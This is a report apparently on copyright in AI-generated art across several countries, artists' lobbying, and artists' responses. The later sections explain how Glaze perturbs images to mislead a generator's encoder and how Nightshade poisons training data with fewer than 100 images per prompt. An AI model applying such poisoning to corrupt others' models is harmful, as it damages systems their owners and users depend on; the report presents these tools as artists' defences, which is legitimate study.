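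Kashtanova did better with *Rose Enigma*, which began as a pen drawing of a masked face with roses. Kashtanova gave the drawing to a generator and asked for a photorealistic cyborg. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the realistic lips or the lighting. It refused another applicant, who had used an AI program to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph, because the photograph was no longer clearly visible in the result.

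An illustrator has a better chance of American copyright protection if she draws first and then uses the generator, or if she paints over the result heavily enough that someone can see what she added. Keeping the sketches and intermediate files would help her prove what she contributed.

### China: a record of choices

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion from the U.S. Copyright Office. In *Li v. Liu*, Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger had illustrated a poem with the picture without asking. The court held that copyright protected the picture and that Li was its author. According to the Copyright Office's summary, the court reasoned that the picture reflected Li's own intellectual effort and taste because he had selected more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments.

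Most of Li's 150 prompts were words and short phrases describing what a single picture should include or avoid, while Allen's figure of 624 counts attempts, so the two numbers can't be compared. Courts and officials disagree mainly about what choosing prompts and settings proves. The Beijing judges gave Li credit for those choices, whereas the Copyright Office would say that Stable Diffusion still generated the woman in the picture.

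Later Chinese claimants have lost because they could not show what creative choices they had made. A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, refused to protect a Midjourney picture of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the claimant could not reproduce the picture or supply original records of how she had adjusted it. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant, because the claimant had kept no record of the process and offered only a reconstruction.

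These decisions are compatible with *Li v. Liu*, but they make it much less useful to anyone who enters a prompt and keeps the result without refining it. *Li v. Liu* doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and the Supreme People's Court has left the question open.

### Japan: an arrest-free test case

Japan's 2024 guidance on AI and copyright lists four things to consider: how detailed the instructions were, how many attempts the user made, whether the user selected from several outputs, and what the user added afterwards. Neither a large number of attempts nor selection counts by itself. But if the user checks each result and revises the instructions in response, the picture may qualify for copyright. The US Copyright Office doesn't give credit for this process, which it compares to rolling the dice again.

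In November 2025 police in Chiba, near Tokyo, referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion of using somebody else's generated picture on a book cover without permission. The person who made it with Stable Diffusion said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. The police evidently thought the picture was a copyright work, but the referral doesn't show that a Japanese court would agree. Under the guidance, the 20,000 prompts would matter only if they helped to shape the picture.

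### The European Union and Britain

EU law protects a work if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning it reflects a person's free and creative choices. In answers to a 2024 questionnaire, member states agreed that generated content could qualify only if the human input in the creative process was "significant", and they saw no need for a new right.

Few courts have ruled on this question. In a Czech case, the claimant said he had used OpenAI's DALL-E to make a picture of hands signing a contract. The court held that an AI tool cannot be an author. The claimant also failed to prove that the picture came from his prompt, so the case is weak evidence of how a European court would treat someone who kept careful records of detailed instructions.

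Britain is unusual because a 1988 statute protects "computer-generated" works that have no human author. The legal author is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work, and protection lasts 50 years from the work's creation. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar rules. Read literally, the British rule could give a user copyright in a picture made from a one-line prompt.

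It isn't certain that the British statute makes the user the author of a generated picture, because the generator's developer also made arrangements necessary for it. In a 2006 case about a computer pool game, an English judge treated the game's designer, not the player, as the author of the images on the screen. Copyright also requires originality, which British courts now connect with a person's creative choices. A picture with no human author might fail that requirement, even though the statute was written to cover such works.

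The British government reviewed the rule in 2021 and kept it, because no court had applied it to AI and officials couldn't tell whether removing it would help or harm innovation. Ministers now plan to remove it, which would require legislation. Pictures made from prompts would then need a human author to qualify for copyright in Britain, as they do in the EU.

### One picture book in five places

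Suppose the illustrator in Bristol is making a picture book about a badger. For the cover, she revises a prompt 40 times, gets 160 pictures and chooses one. She repaints the badger's face and coat and adds a row of lanterns. Inside, she arranges a dozen other generated pictures around a story she wrote.

Her story has copyright everywhere. The table shows the likely position for the rest.

| | The cover picture as generated | The face, coat and lanterns she painted | The arrangement of pictures and story |
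|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | Perhaps, if she kept records of her choices | Yes | Probably |
| Japan | Perhaps, if her revisions shaped the details | Yes | Probably |
| European Union | Only if her creative choices are visible in it | Yes | Probably |
| United Kingdom | Perhaps, under the 1988 rule | Yes | Yes |

Choosing one picture from 160 does not by itself strengthen her claim to copyright under the American or Japanese approach, although a Chinese court might count it alongside her other choices.

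A poster company that copies the whole cover would infringe her copyright in all five places, because it would take the lanterns and the badger's face. But if it cropped the picture to the river and the empty ferry, which she never changed, she probably couldn't stop it from selling the poster in New York. She might be able to in London, at least while the 1988 rule lasts, and in Beijing it could depend on whether she had saved her prompts.

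### Should a prompt be enough?

Supporters of protection say that a good prompt can contain a real artistic plan. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office that someone who gives a generator enough detail for the output to reflect her original conception should count as the author. If her instructions do determine the picture, it is hard to see why their medium should matter. People disagree about whether they do, and a better generator doesn't fully resolve this. Even a model that follows every word of a 300-word prompt has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, which is most of a detailed painting.

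Others argue that copyright encourages people to make things, including pictures made with AI. Opponents reply that software needs no encouragement. This partly overlooks the person using the software, who might need it. But the growth of the stock image marketplace Goldberg studied suggests that doubts about ownership aren't holding people back.

The Office's larger concern is that generated pictures could crowd out work by people, and that stronger rights would make this worse. But refusing copyright is a limited remedy, because it mostly deters clients who need to control a picture for years, such as those commissioning logos, characters or book covers. A café that wants a picture of a raccoon for its menu doesn't care whether another café can copy it, and neither does an advertiser whose campaign ends in a week. Refusing copyright therefore does much less to help illustrators who compete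 for short-lived commissions.

Some people with disabilities use generators because they can't hold a brush. The US Copyright Office says they can have copyright when AI helps them to express something they have created. Its example is the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. His team used AI to make another singer's performance sound like him, and the Office registered the recording. That reasoning would help an artist who can make a rough sketch, but not one who can only describe what she wants, however precisely.

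The American rule also relies on people admitting that they used AI. An illustrator who discloses it gets a narrower registration, while one who says nothing may get a full one, because the Copyright Office usually can't tell by looking. A court can invalidate a registration if the applicant knowingly left out the AI use, but that normally happens only in a lawsuit, and most pictures never lead to one.

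A compromise would be a separate, weaker right for generated pictures, perhaps with a shorter term. Most people who commented on this idea to the Copyright Office opposed it, and the Office found no good case for it. Britain's 50-year rule is already close to such a right, and the government's plan to abolish it suggests that the idea has little support there either.

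## How far have artists' views changed the rules?

British artists opposed an opt-out, and ministers dropped it. Japanese artists asked for a rule requiring permission and didn't get one. Neither result shows how much the artists' views mattered. British ministers might have dropped the opt-out anyway, and Japan's guidance might have favoured developers more if nobody had complained. Crediting artists with a change requires some reason to think the rule would have been different without them.

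Artists have tried to influence the rules through lawsuits, consultation responses, testimony, lobbying, unions and public protest. American artists have used all six, and one of their organisations has published its budget and a list of its meetings.

### The campaign in Washington

Concept artists design characters, costumes and settings for films and games. In December 2022, four months after the release of Stable Diffusion, the Concept Art Association asked the public for $270,000 to take their case to Washington. The largest share, $187,500, was for a full-time lobbyist. Concept Art Association's *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies* lists $285,560 in donations from 5,191 donors, or about $55 each.

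The association first proposed that developers remove all artists' work from existing models, use it again only if the artist opted in, and pay for every picture generated. It also suggested a legal limit on how much of the creative workforce AI could replace.

Over the next ten months, its lobbyist arranged meetings with about a dozen congressional offices, the Copyright Office and the Federal Trade Commission. The association also joined the Copyright Alliance and the Digital Creators Coalition, which makes its own influence harder to identify. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Meets with Legislators Over Generative AI Concerns* describes one joint visit by writers, composers, illustrators, photographers and concept artists.

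The association says its talks with Senator Chris Coons, who chaired the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, led to an invitation for Karla Ortiz to testify. Ortiz, who designed Doctor Strange's costume for Marvel, sits on the association's board and is a plaintiff in *Andersen*. She was one of five witnesses on 12 July 2023. Ortiz (2023) told senators in written testimony that developers used artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation" and that this threatened many American jobs, including her own. At the hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI said there was "no arrangement in place". Fortune (2023) reports that Senator Mazie Hirono then asked Ortiz whether AI companies had ever paid her. Ortiz replied that they had never asked, credited or paid her, although they had used almost all her work.

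Senator Thom Tillis later asked Karla Ortiz which foreign rules the United States should adopt or avoid. She answered that AI companies should obey the same laws as everyone else (Ortiz, 2023, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz*).

The association claims credit for wording in two texts. After it spoke to the staff of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, his plan for AI policy included a promise to support creators on copyright. It also advised Representative Ted Lieu's office on a bill to create an AI commission, and says the bill then limited each industry's seats and guaranteed creators a place. The bill is better evidence of influence, because the association had suggested those specific changes before Lieu introduced it. But this is the association's own account, and neither text became a law on training.

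Public protest had less effect. The Art Newspaper reported that six groups had chosen 2 October 2023 as a day for people to phone or email Congress and ask it to stop corporations from copyrighting AI art. American law largely denied copyright to such pictures, but not because of the protest. Hyperallergic's *Artists Call on Congress to Stop Corporations From Copyrighting AI Art* noted at the time that a federal court had just confirmed that copyright requires a human author.

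Hyperallergic also pointed out that independent visual artists lack the money and unions to fight for their interests. Even a union contract can only limit how a studio uses generators and doesn't bind the company that trained those generators.

### Bills on disclosure

The main bills that artists' groups have supported since then would give artists much less than the association wanted in 2022. They would help an artist find out whether a developer used her work, but would not require the developer to get her permission or pay her.

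| Bill | What an artist would get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act (federal) | A subpoena for a developer's training records | Not passed; introduced in the Senate in July 2025 and the House in January 2026 |
| CLEAR Act (federal) | A notice to the Copyright Office about copyrighted works used in training | Not passed; introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| AB 2013 (California) | A general summary of the training data | In force since 1 January 2026; under challenge in court |
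| AB 412 (California) | An answer within 30 days about her registered works | Held in committee on 13 August 2026 |

Artists supported California's AB 2013, which passed in 2024, but there is little sign that its passage depended on them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) lists five supporters for the first hearing, of which only the Concept Art Association was an artists' group. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, had no outside sponsor and argued that consumers needed to know what AI products had learned from. The Transparency Coalition (2024) reported that actors, authors and music publishers also urged the governor to sign the bill.

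Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn AB 2013, arguing partly that information about its data is a trade secret. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), and xAI appealed. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

AB 412 was much more clearly the artists' own bill. The Concept Art Association sponsored it with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and an association of voice actors. The bill would have let the owner of a registered work ask a developer whether it had trained on the work, and sue for at least $1,000 per violation if the developer didn't answer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee counted more than 23,000 individual supporters in *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). *Standing strong*, by the newsletter writer themuse (2026),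 describes illustrators, storyboard artists and others queuing to speak at the bill's fifth hearing, which most of them attended at their own expense.

The bill passed the state Assembly by 45 votes to 16 and the Senate's judiciary committee by 12 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412* (2025). The California Senate Appropriations Committee then stopped it. Its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) records no reason for the decision, so it is unclear from the record whether cost, lobbying or legal doubts mattered most. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

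Opponents had used the artists' earlier progress as an argument against the bill. A coalition of business groups said AB 2013 made the bill unnecessary. Alajaji (2026), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed to the pending lawsuits as proof that copyright owners were not powerless. Opponents also said that small developers could not afford the searches and that California should wait until courts had decided whether training infringes.

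California could not have given artists much more, because Congress controls copyright and a state law requiring permission for training would probably be invalid. The judiciary committee's staff thought a duty to disclose would probably survive the Copyright Act's express limit on state laws, but they weren't sure it would survive an implied limit. Even if AB 412 had passed, it would not have helped the illustrator in Bristol unless she had registered her fox in the United States. The bill also exempted models trained only on free public datasets.

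Artists are a small part of the group seeking new rules from Congress. Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) lists supporters of the CLEAR Act who come mostly from music, film, television and publishing. *Bipartisan Senate bill would require mandatory AI training transparency* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff based the bill on one of his own from 2024. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes other proposals that would go further and make developers liable for training on at least some copyrighted works.

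None of these federal bills has become law, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. In March 2026 the White House wrote that it believes training on copyrighted works is lawful, acknowledged "arguments to the contrary", and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. Chen, a law student at Berkeley, warns that the president might veto the TRAIN Act if Congress passed it.

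### What the Copyright Office accepted

Ortiz and another concept artist, Matthew Cunningham, spoke at one of the Copyright Office's listening sessions in 2023. The Office then invited written comments and received more than 10,000, including some from artists' organisations such as the Graphic Artists Guild.

The US Copyright Office gave artists a mixed response. Some people had asked for legal protection against imitation of an artist's style. In a July 2024 report on digital replicas, the Office took the concern seriously but declined to recommend such a right. In its 2025 report on training, it accepted that imitating style could harm the market for the originals, much as the Guild had complained. The Office also accepted that developers may reasonably need to copy whole works, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright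 Issues*.

The passage on style is probably the closest visual artists have come to changing American thinking about fair use, though other creators also complained about competition. President Trump dismissed the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, a day after the report came out. Transparency Coalition's *In the news* presents the dismissal as his response to the report, which is consistent with the timing but not proven by it.

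### Five places compared

The table compares the main requests from artists and their allies with what governments did.

| | What artists asked for | What changed, and when | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permission, payment and disclosure | California required general summaries, from January 2026; no federal law | Consumer, labour, publishing and music groups also supported the California law |
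| Britain | Permission and disclosure | Ministers withdrew support for an opt-out in March 2026; no duty to disclose | Famous musicians, authors and newspapers; weak evidence of economic gains |
| European Union | Permission instead of an opt-out | Developers had to respect opt-outs and publish summaries, from August 2025; the opt-out stayed | The opt-out dates from 2019; music, publishing and news groups also lobbied |
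| Japan | Permission, or a ban | Guidance in March 2024 limited some fine-tuning; the exception stayed | The guidance interprets an exception in force since 2019 |
| Australia | Permission | The government ruled out a general exception in October 2025, but was considering narrower ones in 2026 | The music industry's campaign; the law already required permission |

Artists and their allies did best where they were defending existing law. Britain and Australia already required permission for commercial training, so governments there could satisfy artists by leaving the law unchanged. In Japan and the EU, artists failed to persuade lawmakers to replace copyright exceptions that were older than Stable Diffusion.

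Research on lobbying suggests that this is normal. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that most policies had not changed after four years. The side with more money did not reliably win, but the side defending the existing policy had a big advantage. Five places are too few to prove that the same happened here, but earlier law explains the results at least as well as the strength of artists' feelings does.

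Britain is the best evidence that opposition mattered. The government had a large majority in the House of Commons and could probably have passed its preferred plan if nobody had objected. Ministers gave the creative industries' rejection of the plan as a reason for retreating. But the government refused to make AI developers disclose the works they train on, as creators had wanted.

In the EU, a rule change followed a campaign by artists, but the evidence doesn't show that the campaign caused it. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rule on copyright in training data. The Parliament added one in June 2023, a few months after artists started the European Guild for AI Regulation. The timing is consistent with artists having influenced the change, but ChatGPT had also become famous since the original proposal, and other creative industries were lobbying too.

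Japanese officials answered creators' complaints, but the exception stayed the same despite almost 25,000 comments on the draft guidance. Large numbers of comments often have little effect. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), Balla, Beck and colleagues found that the US Environmental Protection Agency responded less to mass comment campaigns than to other submissions. An agency that can only interpret a statute also has little room to respond, however many comments it receives.

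### Artists or the music industry?

Visual artists have mostly asked for the same things as musicians, authors and newspapers, so it is hard to tell whose pressure worked. In Australia, the head of the music body APRA AMCOS told songwriters that the October 2025 decision was "your victory" and said that 4,274 of them had given the organisation a mandate by answering a survey (Ormston, 2025). Photographers and painters could make a similar claim.

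Style is a better test of visual artists' influence, because they care about it more than most of their allies do. None of the five governments has given artists a right to stop imitations of their style. Performers have had more success with the closest equivalent, AI imitations of their voices and faces. The White House has asked Congress to protect people from these, and British ministers have promised a consultation on them. This may be partly because actors and musicians have strong unions and large companies on their side. Lawmakers also had a legal reason to treat voices and styles differently, because a voice identifies one person, while thousands of illustrators may use faded blues and loose outlines.

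### Investment and foreign competition

Australia's experience suggests that hopes of investment can reopen a question that creators thought was settled in their favour. Their demands didn't change much between the decision of October 2025 and the leaked slides of September 2026, but AI companies offered to invest in data centres during that time. The order of events doesn't prove that the offers caused the rethink. Harfield (2026) reports in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* that opposition was growing. In Britain, by contrast, ministers found little evidence that an exception would attract investment, which made it easier to give creators what they wanted.

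Competition between countries has had a clearer effect on the American government's position. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) reports that the Justice Department told the judge in the OpenAI case that restricting training could let China overtake the United States. But competition doesn't lead every government to the same rule. Hong Kong competes with Singapore, which has a broad copyright exception, yet its government decided in July 2026 that it didn't need one for AI training, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026).

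Artists' lawsuits may have delayed new laws. The White House, the British government and the opponents of AB 412 all cited unfinished court cases as a reason to wait. Harfield counts eight new AI copyright suits in November 2026 alone.

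## How have the disputes changed artists' working practices?

While lawmakers wait for the courts, artists have to decide whether to keep posting their work online. Hiding it from AI companies may also hide it from clients. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 1,100 artists, nearly all of whom posted their work online. Of those who did, 53% had already started posting less or taking pictures down, or expected to. More than half of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers.

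Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, mostly professionals, for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), and 83% had done something in response to AI art. Some posted less or shared smaller copies, and others changed websites. The most common response, from about 120 of the artists, was to use Glaze, a program that alters pictures to confuse AI models. That share is probably higher than among artists generally, because two of the researchers helped to build Glaze and the team relied on artists' own networks to recruit participants.

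### Leaving a website

In June 2024 the portfolio site Cara grew from 100,000 to 700,000 users in five days as artists left Instagram, according to *ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026). Jingna Zhang, the photographer who is suing Google, founded Cara, which doesn't accept AI-generated pictures.

Another group of artists left Instagram and Facebook in the autumn of 2026, after Meta, which owns both, proposed new terms for business accounts. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) quotes a CNN report that the terms would let Meta's software copy material from account holders' outside websites, including portfolios and online shops. An artist with a business account could therefore have exposed her own website to copying even if she kept her best pictures off Instagram.

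Megan Wimberley, who founded the group Cowgirl Artists of America, called for a "Meta blackout" in October and began deleting her accounts. Meta postponed its new terms twice, the second time indefinitely, and its existing terms still apply. InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram* (2026) attributes the delay to pressure from creators, while Meta said only that it was talking to "stakeholders".

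That November, *Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves* (Foley, 2026) described a similar reaction to the craft marketplace's new AI policy. Farewell posts are a poor guide to how many people leave, since those who stay have no reason to announce it. Instagram was also many artists' main way to find clients.

Closing online accounts doesn't stop other people from using an artist's pictures. The British watercolourist Matty Burnham found that somebody had made AI versions of his paintings and listed them through fake profiles on Facebook, Instagram and the shop platform Shopify. Artists who have closed their accounts may take longer to notice an impostor.

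### ArtStation and DeviantArt

Artists have also tried to change the websites they use. In late 2022 they filled the front page of ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with game and film artists, with "No AI" images. 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* quotes Jon Neimeister, a lead artist on the game *SMITE*, who warned that art directors would stop looking for talent there if generated pictures flooded the site. Stanton's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* reports that some users deleted their accounts. ArtStation eventually banned the protest images.

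ArtStation gave artists a "NoAI" tag, a line in a web page's code that tells AI developers not to use the pictures. The site's new terms prohibited companies from training image generators on tagged work, but artists had to turn the tag on themselves. ArtStation explained in *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) that it didn't want to "become a gatekeeper" whose terms held back AI research. Nanitchkov, the illustrator who designed the "No AI" logo, wanted the tag on by default, according to PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs*.

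DeviantArt had invented the tag a month earlier, when it launched its own image generator, DreamUp. At first it too expected artists to opt out, but after complaints it applied the tag to everyone's pictures. Few other websites copied the idea. In October 2024 Liu and colleagues found the tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

ArtStation's artists got the default they wanted almost four years after the protest. The software company KitBash bought the site in August 2026 and soon applied the tag to all new and existing work. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* says the site is also blocking known AI crawlers, while still letting search engines in. Plunkett found that professional artists' reactions ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late". The change can't protect pictures that developers have already copied, but it could still protect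 new work.

ArtStation still allows AI-generated pictures. Artists asked why it didn't simply ban them, according to *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026). ArtStation's new owners have promised to stop generated pictures from burying other work in search results, but they haven't explained how.

### Blocking crawlers

An artist with her own website can use a robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers not to visit it, but 59% of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of this group said they would probably use it, even though 77% of them doubted that AI companies would obey it. Of the 38 artists who already knew about the file and had their own websites, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine said they couldn't edit it.

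The researchers also examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' organisations. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting companies, and an artist's hosting company largely determined what they could do. The table shows five of these companies.

| Service | Share of artists' websites | What the artist could change | Sites that refused AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
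| Squarespace | 20.7% | A switch that refuses AI crawlers | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix, paid version | 9.3% | The whole file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | Search engine crawlers only | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | Nothing | 100% |

Carbonmade disallowed AI crawlers in every customer's robots.txt file. Artists on Squarespace could do the same by changing one setting, but five in six hadn't. Many had probably never noticed the setting, whereas the people in the survey had just read about robots.txt. This suggests that default settings protect more artists than an option they have to find.

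To test whether crawlers obey the file, the researchers set up two websites that used it to refuse them and recorded visits for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed, including the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl use to collect web pages in bulk. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. The ninth, which fetches pages when ChatGPT users request them, visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed in a separate test.

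The results were much worse for 23 crawlers run by other companies for ChatGPT add-ons. Only one reliably read and obeyed the file. However, these crawlers matter less for training because they fetch pages to answer a user's request.

Artists therefore seem to have been too pessimistic about the big companies' training crawlers, at least in that test. But the researchers could recognise only crawlers that identified themselves, so they would have missed any program posing as an ordinary visitor.

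A website can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler, which works whether or not the crawler cooperates. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, offers this as a one-click setting, which blocked 17 AI crawlers in the researchers' tests. But Google and Apple each use one crawler for both search and collecting training data, so blocking it could remove a portfolio from the search results of artists who need clients to find them. Artists who want to stay in search results but refuse training still need an entry in robots.txt.

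Big publishers can bargain by blocking training crawlers, but an illustrator who does the same is unlikely to be offered a deal. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites stopped blocking OpenAI's training crawler, many of them after their owners signed licensing deals with the company.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 for artists who want to keep showing their pictures. It changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. It mainly defends against fine-tuning on one artist's work. Shan and colleagues report that such fine-tuning could imitate a style from as few as 20 pictures, in under 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

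Suppose the illustrator in Bristol wants to protect her fox. Glaze first makes a copy of the picture in a very different style, such as thick swirls of oil paint. It then looks for small changes to her original that make a generator's encoder, the part that turns a picture into a grid of numbers, produce almost the same grid as it would for the oil version. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x_T)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x,\,x+\delta)\le p$$

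where x is her picture, δ the changes, x_T the copy in the other style and E the encoder. D measures how different the altered picture looks to a person, and p is the most difference the artist will accept. A higher p gives stronger protection but leaves more visible marks.

An artist posts an altered picture of a fox that still looks like a watercolour. If somebody fine-tunes a model on 20 of her pictures altered in this way, the model links her name to swirling oil paint and produces that when a user asks for her style.

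Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge the results of Glaze. Of those asked, 92% said the changes were too small to spoil the art, and 93% rated the protection successful. When an artist had altered only a quarter of the pictures she had online, 87.2% still rated it successful, which matters because most artists posted a lot of work before Glaze existed. Artists know best whether an imitation looks right, but they might notice a flaw that a client looking for a cheap book cover would overlook.

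Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is meant to damage what a model learns about a subject. An artist could use it to alter a picture of a dog so that the model processes it more like a cat, while keeping the caption "dog". A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when users ask for dogs. The researchers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil the results for one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. So few can be enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one subject.

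Glaze protects the artist who uses it. Nightshade does little to protect its user directly and is meant to make unlicensed copying riskier for developers. *Nightshade* (2023) suggests that such tools could encourage developers and copyright owners to negotiate licences, but the deals described so far have other likely explanations, such as the size of a publisher's archive.

Later research has weakened this kind of protection.

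Both tools spread quickly. The Week's *Nightshade* reported more than 250,000 downloads of the tool in five days. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, said people downloaded Glaze five million times in 21 months, and University of Chicago Magazine later put the total at almost seven million. The number of users must be smaller, because one artist may download several versions. But the download counts leave out people who use the web version, which Fu says the team made for artists whose computers couldn't run the program.

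### Conventions, prizes and shops

Artists have had some of their clearest successes with fan conventions, where many of them sell prints. At San Diego Comic-Con's 2025 art show, 116 artists sold more than 800 items, according to Comics Beat's *SDCC changes art show policy, bans AI-created material*. The show used to accept AI-generated pictures if exhibitors labelled them and didn't sell them. Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* says the rule attracted no attention for two years. Artists then complained online, and in January 2026 the show banned anything made with AI "either partially or wholly" (quoted in Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show*, 2026).

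The evidence that artists caused Comic-Con to ban AI art is better than the evidence that they caused most laws. In 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*, an artist named Oreglia said the show's organiser had said he couldn't change the policy until artists' complaints put pressure on the office. Comic-Con didn't comment, but her account of his words fits the timing.

Other conventions had already acted against AI art. GalaxyCon, which runs fan conventions in several American cities, announced a ban in August 2025. The next month, Dragon Con's organisers called the police to escort out a vendor accused of selling AI art. Futurism also quotes DC Comics president Jim Lee, who said in October 2025 that the publisher would not support AI, "Not now, not ever".

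In September 2026, UK Games Expo banned products made "completely or in significant part" with AI. Exhibitors may still use AI for spell checking, minor editing and accessibility, according to *UK Games Expo bans AI-generated work via a new policy* (Chan, 2026). Organisers can close the stand of anyone who refuses to remove a banned item. Three weeks later, the Expo apologised because one of its social media posts contained AI-assisted artwork (Girdwood, 2026, *UK Games Expo apologises after social media post*). The next show is in June 2027, so the organisers have yet to enforce the ban on the exhibition floor.

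Game awards and shops have treated generated art differently. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used generated images during development, although they had since replaced them. The game shop Steam allows generated art but has required developers to disclose it since January 2024. Two years later Steam's owner, Valve, clarified that the rule covers what players see, not tools that only speed up the work.

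Most of these rules apply no matter how the developer trained the generator. Comic-Con's rule bars prints made with Midjourney, and it would bar prints made with a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures. The rule is also stricter than American copyright law. An illustrator who repaints part of a generated book cover can register what she added, but she couldn't hang the cover in Comic-Con's San Diego show.

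### Records, contracts and licensed generators

Organisers often can't tell by looking whether somebody used AI, so an artist may need to prove that she didn't. Sketches, layered files or a screen recording would help. The same records could support a copyright claim if she used a generator for part of the picture. Dean (2026) reports in *AI art is making artists embrace something digital art spent years avoiding* that some digital artists also deliberately leave flaws in their work. These flaws may please buyers, but they are weaker proof than sketches, since a generator can imitate a rough brushstroke.

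A freelancer can also use her contracts to restrict training. When the Bristol illustrator sells a book cover, she can prohibit the publisher from training on it or licensing it for training, and require the publisher to refuse AI crawlers on its website. These terms would cover copies that her own robots.txt file doesn't. But they bind only the publisher, not the owner of a crawler that copies the cover from a bookshop's website. A publisher with plenty of other illustrators to choose from may also refuse these terms.

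Some clients also restrict artists' use of image generators. Since 2023, Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, has required its artists to make finished work without them.

Survey estimates of how many artists use image generators vary widely. Training the generators on licensed work could persuade some who refuse to use them. One artist told Shan and colleagues that if developers asked permission and paid, "I would have no problem" with the software.

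Adobe Firefly is the best-known generator marketed this way, but it may not meet the standards of artists who choose it for ethical reasons. Adobe's stock contributors had no real way to opt out of having their work used for training. The company also said in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from other AI generators, whose developers may not have licensed the images they trained on.

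### Does practice follow the law?

The law gives American illustrators a reason to register their work and European illustrators a reason to post machine-readable objections to AI training. Such objections would do little for an illustrator in Japan. These incentives don't show how many artists have registered pictures or reserved their rights because of AI.

Meta's plans in 2025 are a clearer example of law affecting what artists could do. People in Europe had until 27 May to object before Meta trained its models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the broadcasters' association EBU (2025). Users in the United States had no equivalent right. The European right came from data protection law rather than copyright, so it covered holiday photos as well as illustrations.

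Liu and colleagues suggest that European artists may know more about robots.txt because of the EU's AI Act, but they didn't compare countries. More than half of their participants lived in North America and a quarter in Europe. They also found that popular websites added more restrictions on AI crawlers after August 2024, around the time the Act came into force. The timing is consistent with the Act causing the increase, but they didn't separate European websites from others, and many of the sites belonged to large companies with lawyers to help them follow new rules.

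Artists in different countries have made many of the same changes. ArtStation applies its new default to every artist on the site, and an illustrator in Tokyo can download Glaze as easily as one in Chicago. Conventions in San Diego and Birmingham have adopted similar bans, although American law generally denies copyright in purely generated pictures and British law may still grant it. In these cases, artists' practice seems to depend more on the websites they use and the events where they sell than on their country's copyright law.
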